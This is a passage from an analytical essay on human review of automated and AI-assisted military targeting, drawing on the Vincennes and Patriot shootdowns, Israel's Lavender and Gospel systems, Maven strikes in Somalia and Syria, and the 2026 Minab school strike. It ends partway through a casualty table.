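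These figures are out of date. CSIS states that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the 2023–2024 exercises, which is plausible given how quickly computer vision has advanced. But the explainer's evidence concerns speed rather than accuracy. It cites an unnamed official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. An officer cannot judge from these speeds or the older 60 percent figure how far to trust a label today.

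Even a current accuracy figure would need more detail. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, and software finds 90 of the tanks but mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks. It will label 190 vehicles as tanks, and 100 of those labels will be wrong. Its makers could truthfully advertise that it finds 90 percent of tanks and classifies 99 percent of other vehicles correctly, but the officer using it needs to know that more than half of its "tank" labels are false.

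### What a better trial would measure

The organisations that want these systems are well placed to test whether the software runs, whether crews can use it and whether it saves time, because they have the crews, the scenarios and the authority to change the software overnight. The DASH results are strong evidence that AI can draft plans faster than people, and reasonable evidence that its best drafts are good. But the same organisations choose the problems and what to publish, and their articles on the five events give no figure for how often crews caught bad advice.

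The articles also do not report how often crews refused good advice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an older test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. A trial should establish whether he was right.

The trials were also too short to show the effects of fatigue. Simulations in July 2025 lasted 45 minutes, and crews in September had an hour for their problems. Air Force human performance specialists collected workload data in July, but Henley's article doesn't include the results. The published accounts don't report how crews and software perform when an enemy plants decoys or false data. A decoy could be more dangerous than an ordinary error, because the enemy can design it to fool the officer as well as the software.

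The Air Force could measure most of this without designing a new kind of event. In July 2026 it already had software that assessed each run as it happened. Organisers could put an invalid plan at the top of the list in four of 20 problems and give the same set to ten crews, for a total of 40 planted errors. If the crews caught 30, the true detection rate would probably be between about 60 and 90 percent, which is precise enough to show whether the crews' review is a useful check or a formality. Organisers could then repeat the exercise in the last hour of a twelve-hour shift, with an opposing team free to use decoys.

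## Investigations of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

The DASH crews knew that a bad plan would not kill anyone, but the crews in two air-defence disasters believed an attack was seconds away when they acted. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes crew acted against correct data in their own computers, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect classifications.

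### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, connects a radar to computers that track aircraft and display them to the crew. It also records what it tracks, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the tapes with the crew's memories. Their findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used, four minutes after the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats.

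| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded (distance in nautical miles) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft at 47 miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, same code | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship told its headquarters that it intended to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft |
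| 10:22 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Soon afterwards, an operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The ship fired two missiles |

Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. By then he had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. An approaching F-14 would have left him little time to decide, but the aircraft was an airliner, so the deadline resulted from the crew mistaking it for an F-14.

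Aegis did not identify the aircraft, contrary to a common account of the disaster in which the system identified it as civilian and the crew ignored this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Operators could see that the aircraft was climbing steadily and that its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, was replying in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Both facts fitted an airliner, but military aircraft can also use Mode III, and Iranian ones sometimes followed civilian routes.

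The crew supplied the labels on the screens. One operator entered "unknown-assumed enemy" when the aircraft flew out over the water, and another tagged it "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. Fogarty concluded only that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on the system's data, not that the system had identified the aircraft correctly.

### Why the crew believed in an F-14

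The F-14 report also began with a machine reading. The identification supervisor had a separate instrument that queried transponders within a certain range, and he had to move that range by hand as an aircraft moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the range off the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The instrument briefly displayed a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never attached this code to the airliner. The supervisor probably saw a real signal and assigned it to the wrong aircraft. The instrument's design made this error easy to make.

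An F-14 was also plausible. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's warnings, and the crew took its silence as a bad sign. But some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an "unknown aircraft", which an airline pilot would have had little reason to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency.

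The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose own console should have shown the aircraft climbing. He repeated them on the command circuit at every opportunity, eventually shouting. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but passed the reports on. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" people he had worked with and thought reliable.

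Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously change the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) discusses a third possibility. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then changed the number to 4131. It later gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's descent instead of the airliner's data. The Aegis tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, but they don't show that the coordinator made the same mistake.

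Ding argues that the display deserves more of the blame. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had urged in the 1970s that the display show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without that indicator, an operator had to read the altitude twice and compare the numbers. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would probably have corrected an operator who had mixed up altitude and distance. It might also have helped one who expected an attack, but it would have made the mistake over track numbers worse, because the arrow for the landing aircraft would have pointed down.

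The gun battle made checking harder. One of the ship's two guns jammed, so the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and equipment fell from the desks. The main voice circuit was overloaded. Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and the large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him.

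Crowe doubted that the reports of a descent changed the decision, since even a climbing F-14 could have attacked. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits the captain's behaviour better. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. The reports of a descent were among the few new pieces of evidence he received after that, and they reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

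The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft climb. The frigate's captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close and was emitting no fighter radar signals, so the available data could be interpreted as less alarming. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. The captain also described his reasoning after he knew the outcome.

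### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that its designers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, where its software is much more likely to misclassify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That advice changed after the 1991 Gulf War, because Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles had convinced the Army that crews could rely on the mode.

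The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have threatened the battery, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. The aircraft's transponder should have marked it as friendly but had probably lost power, though FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the transponder had seemed to the two airmen to be working normally.

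The crew had little else to check against. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode", which refers to its communications equipment and does not mean that the battery fired by itself. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

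After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the control system in automatic mode. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Interference between Patriot radars had created a false ballistic missile track. Hawley reports that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18.

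The Tornado's crew died because soldiers believed a label and fired in self-defence. In the second shootdown, the soldiers also believed the false track, but the director had not yet decided to shoot. Because of the system's settings, his order to prepare caused it to fire. A director more sceptical of the software might still have given that order if he did not know, or had forgotten, what it would do.

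### What the Patriot crews had learned

The Defense Science Board found that crews' training had taught them to trust the software. Automatic operation would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

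According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Training rewarded them for completing drills in the right order, which prepared them poorly for deciding that the machine was wrong. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

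Better training would help, but Hawley doubts it can solve the whole problem. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Why no single rule of trust works

Telling crews to trust the machine would probably have helped on the Vincennes, where the computers had the right altitude. The Patriot crews followed that instruction, and three airmen died. Telling crews to trust people instead would have failed on the Vincennes, because the captain's adviser trusted his colleagues and ignored the number on his own screen.

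It helps crews to distinguish measurements from interpretations when judging a system's output. Altitude on the Vincennes was a measurement, and both the radar and the aircraft's own transponder showed a climb. The Patriot software's label "anti-radiation missile" was an interpretation of an aircraft's behaviour and deserved less trust. This distinction doesn't cover every case, since the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was a false detection. To recognise that error, a crew would have needed a second source not affected by the same interference, such as a different kind of radar elsewhere.

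The remedies differ too. The Vincennes crew already had the correct altitude on its screens, so a clearer display or a habit of reading the altitude aloud might have been enough. A Patriot crew cut off from other radars could have watched its own display for the full minute without learning that the "missile" was a Tornado.

General distrust would also have been dangerous, because a crew that refused every doubtful shot would spare friendly aircraft but might let a real missile through. All nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 were real, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But in the 1991 war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

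### What the military changed

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large displays and making the identification supervisor's instrument follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe also asked for a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the kind of information Jaffe had wanted. Fogarty also proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. These exercises could show how often a crew shoots at the wrong aircraft, much as planted errors do for targeting software. The defense secretary approved the report and sent it to the Navy for action, but that doesn't show how many of the changes the Navy made.

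After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, took the more drastic step of barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. No more missiles came during that war, so the rule was not tested against them. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

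The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But by 2017 training was not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Those tests are stronger evidence of whether the changes worked than the absence of another famous shootdown, which might only mean that crews had fewer opportunities to make the mistake.

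### The limits of accident investigations

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them. He had written a paper in 1992 warning of such accidents, and a member of the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything. The warning makes his explanation more credible, but he has a personal interest in being right, and the paper was not published until 2005.

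Evidence gathered before an accident partly avoids this problem. Ding cites a government audit of Aegis testing based on interviews conducted from September 1987 to March 1988, months before the Vincennes fired. The auditors found that crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of a test attack. This supports the view that the Navy had not tested its crews and displays under realistic conditions, whatever caused the error on 3 July.

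Memory errors also make the shootdown harder to reconstruct. Several of the Vincennes crew later remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling. The crew members apparently remembered a real reading but placed it before the launch. The tapes are incomplete, because they did not record what the captain and two other senior officers did at their consoles.

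Accident reports also cover only failures, so on their own they cannot establish how often failures occur. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 percent by counting three incidents among 12 engagements, but in one of the three an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery that had not launched anything. Across 41,000 sorties, the two losses amount to about one in 20,000. The rate per engagement is more useful for judging how far to trust a decision to fire, and the rate per sortie is more useful for judging the risk to a pilot.

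The Vincennes was investigated because of the shootdown, and Fogarty's report does not examine how crews made decisions in ordinary encounters. It does give totals: American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown, and only two of those challenges went to airliners. Some of those crews may have made the same mistakes as the Vincennes crew but avoided a shootdown because the pilot turned away.

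The organisations that investigate shootdowns often have their own interests to protect. Crowe had first told the public that the Iranian aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, and that leaked findings blamed the crew rather than the system. The head of a Navy Aegis programme office led the technical team that analysed the tapes. Even so, testimony from the USS Sides supported the recorded climb and transponder code, so the finding that Aegis had correct data is probably sound.

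Institutional interests may have had more effect on which questions the investigators asked. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report and none to RCA, the manufacturer. Ding has a reason to stress the company's role, because he theorizes that poor contact between developers and users causes such accidents. But a report that never mentions the manufacturer can't establish that the design wasn't at fault. Even the ship's location is disputed, since the crew's warnings to the airliner placed it in international waters and Ding places it in Iranian territorial waters.

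The British and American accounts of the Tornado shootdown also differ. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification and that the transponder was one of several contributory factors. The British account is more convincing because it covers both a British failure and the weaknesses in Patriot's classification rules and training.

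The public learned even less about the F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary stated that soldiers had violated standard procedures but did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified. Much of the public explanation therefore comes from Hawley, an Army employee who was willing to describe what had gone wrong.

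## Users' accounts and strike records from Gaza, Somalia and Syria

Outsiders who study AI-assisted strikes in war can rarely question the people involved or replay what their computers recorded, as investigators of the Vincennes shootdown could. For Gaza they rely mainly on what Israeli officers told journalists. Those officers can describe how they reviewed a target, but not how typical they were of other officers. For Somalia the main sources are counts of strikes and deaths, which cover a whole campaign but don't show how anyone made decisions.

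### The Gospel and Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza gave anonymous accounts for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They described the Gospel, which marks buildings that the army believes militants use, and Lavender, which marks people. The military has acknowledged the Gospel, and said in November 2023 that the system recommends targets to a human analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before.

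According to the officers, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the features of known members and looks for them in everyone else. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for this kind of system, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. People who score above a threshold become possible targets, and at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

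In earlier wars the army had reserved such attacks for a few dozen senior militants, and officers had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target of this kind. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

### Twenty seconds per target

About two weeks into the war, analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent were right. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior targets, the sources said, the only check on identity was whether the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human,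 apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to estimate how many civilians each strike would kill.

B. exaggerates slightly, since the check could catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using. But it couldn't catch one he had given to his son or brother, and B. says that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

The 90 percent figure may also overstate the list's accuracy. A sample of several hundred is large enough, but it describes the list only at the threshold in use that day. B. recalls that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If 20,000 names were 90 percent right and a lower threshold added 17,000 that were only 70 percent right, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the analysts who checked the sample defined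 a Hamas operative as loosely, they would have counted such workers as correctly identified.

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Two hundred officers working eight-hour shifts could finish the longer reviews in less than 12 days. Israel had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, though they had other work too, and a thorough check could take much longer than half an hour. Still, much of the time scarcity seems to have been induced. One source defended the practice by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and time.

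### The military's reply

Israel's military, the IDF, denies most of this. In the version of its statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and says that it has no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

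The military's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The tool was used in 2021 and may not have been Lavender.

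Further evidence supports the military's description of Lavender as a database. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, sixteen of whom described databases, including Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. A database can also store scores calculated by another program, so the two descriptions don't necessarily conflict. Either way, the review depends on whether an officer treated a listing as a lead or as proof.

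Kingsley reports that the way officers confirmed someone as a militant depended on the unit. Some did so only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The most plausible account is that practice varied, because this fits both the testimony and the existence of a directive that required more. The directive is evidence of what analysts were required to do, but not that they did it when commanders were pressing them for targets.

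The six officers described their own part in killing civilians, so some units probably worked as they said. It is much less clear how many did. Only B. gave the 20-second figure, and since all the sources are anonymous, the New York Times's three officers may be among +972's six. The sources also disagree about dates. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants' homes lasted only a week or two, but others said that the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war and that the tracking list reached tens of thousands some weeks later. Nobody has published the number of strikes that began with a Lavender listing. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

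### Who decided?

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers often had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, though they could sometimes risk five and, rarely, ten or more. +972 Magazine's sources said the early limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians, and B. said that it later fell to five and then rose again. The military acknowledges that it changed its rules of engagement, but says that they remained lawful and that it faced an unprecedented kind of war.

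A simple calculation shows how much such a limit matters. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such homes and Lavender is wrong about ten of the men. The strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians. The other 900 would still die because commanders had decided to attack men at home and accept ten civilian deaths for each.

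Officers couldn't apply the limit precisely either. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the New York Times that intelligence officers routinely used a crude model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate the share of residents who had left each sector, and applied that share to every building in it. If 70 percent of a sector's residents had left, the model would predict 12 people in a building that once housed 40, even if 60 displaced people were sheltering there. One strike targeted a money changer whose location officers had last checked seven hours earlier. He wasn't there, and the strike killed two women. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

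If the six officers are right, commanders decided which kinds of people to kill and how many civilians could die with them, Lavender selected most of the names, and the reviewing officer decided very little. If the military is right, analysts and commanders judged every case themselves, which makes them more responsible for the deaths because they can't blame a hurried check or a bad score.

Kingsley's reporting mostly blames the commanders' rules, and +972 Magazine's commentary *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also stresses the role of people. That seems right, but the software still mattered because of the number of targets it supplied. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Permission to kill 20 civilians per strike does far less harm when officers have a few hundred names than when they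 have tens of thousands.

People at low levels also made large decisions. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. A person fully controlled that decision, but a rule requiring human approval of each strike wouldn't have prevented it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. Shabibi dates the arrival of Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, to December 2017, relying on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and compares the two years before the arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below give the results as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project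 Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

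The risk per strike may not have increased. The rates of one in seven and a little over one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and just over 30 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed at nearly the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for American strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

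The War Horse, an American news site that covers the military, notes that the Obama administration widened the authority to strike in 2016, and cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes that year. If Airwars counted those 19 the same way as the 64, about 45 of the 64 took place in 2017, so strikes were increasing before Maven arrived.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars builds its records from official statements, local news, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that such broad criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. An archived version of Airwars' dataset, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only confirmed reports and those Airwars graded as fair. The new analysis counts at least 104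 deaths in four years, so it probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has revised its records. The US military had confirmed only five deaths since 2007, a figure too low to serve as a check on either number.

The date when software arrived at a base also does not show that anyone used it. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, some special operators found an early version of Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. Some of the 153 strikes may have involved no AI.

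The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that AI caused the increase, but the article acknowledges the other factors. It calls establishing AI's role in enough cases "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi makes the more careful claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that claim, and they don't support the Palantir spokesperson's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. But they can't show that Maven increased harm either, because it might have made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made strikes more dangerous.

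Comparing deaths per strike doesn't solve this problem, because Maven's purpose was partly to find more targets. If Maven led to 40 strikes that would not otherwise have happened, the deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, even if it misidentified nobody. A fair estimate would require knowing how many strikes the same commanders would have carried out under the same rules without Maven.

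### The van at Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike on the night of 26 October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a van that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the three men inside, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He says that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

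Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but people decided that it was hostile, and the evidence that it was hostile is poor. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examines a confidential 2020 Pentagon report. According to the report, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. near an intersection where American forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards soldiers about 344 metres away and drove 165 metres along the road. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, then hit it when it kept moving. NPR calculates that even at 15 miles per hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react.

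The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored a warning. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, suggesting weapons on board, but investigators couldn't establish what had exploded. They apparently never contacted Barakat. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR's reporting but did not publish the results.

The troops did have a reason to hurry, because a van carrying a bomb at 15 miles per hour would have reached the soldiers in about 27 seconds. The time scarcity was inherent, unlike much of the pressure in Gaza. Earlier detection could have given the troops more time to send a clearer warning, but they let the van drive nearly halfway to the soldiers before trying to stop it. Maven had improved the search but had not helped anyone tell farm workers from fighters.

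Its exact influence is unknown. NPR's article doesn't mention Maven, and the published accounts don't show how long before 11:26 the software flagged the vehicle, or whether the troops would soon have noticed it anyway, in which case the detection may have changed nothing.

### The records that are missing

The US military may not be able to tell whether AI was involved in a particular strike of its own. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first saw "no indication" that AI was involved, then said that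 the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore meant. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

An easy start would be to label each strike file to show whether Maven was used. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with the target until the strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country and months, under the same rules. They would still have to allow for commanders using Maven more often on difficult targets.

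For Gaza, the most useful records would show how long each reviewer spent, what evidence they opened, the threshold and casualty limit in force, and every refusal with its reason. Review times alone could mislead, because a 20-second approval may follow a week of work by someone else, so the records would have to cover every step from the target's first listing to the strike.

Knowing how many names officers refused, and why, would be more informative, even if nobody knew which names were wrong. If Lavender was wrong about ten names in every 100 and officers refused only two, at least eight wrong names got through. If they refused 15, they might have caught every error, and their reasons would help show whether they had. Armies don't always keep such records. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found after the 2021 war that the Gospel had lacked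 data on what was not a target, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and rejected.

Evaluating strikes also requires counting the people killed. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the New York Times that Israel's military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews, which left little basis for assessing the model that predicted those deaths. Less information is now public about strikes in Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that strikes have since reached a record number.

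## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Journalists have traced the mistake through the targeting cycle to a database entry that had been wrong for about ten years.

The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong, though by mid-October the US government had still not accepted responsibility. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in the New York Times article *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that American forces hit the school. The forces had been attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same block. A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise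 missile hitting the base, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks.

### The strike and its victims

The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff started phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45, but a teacher and a father who survived the strike both said it happened at around 11:20.

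Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school and how far apart. A long gap might have given someone time to stop the later ones. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile the principal moved children to a prayer room and phoned their parents, which would have taken several minutes. But the teacher, who was in the schoolyard, remembered less than a minute between missiles, and the father, who was at the entrance, remembered five or ten seconds. A short gap seems more likely, because both of them were there and the calls to parents had begun before the first explosion. The last real chance to prevent the deaths was therefore probably before launch.

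| Source | Killed | Children among them |
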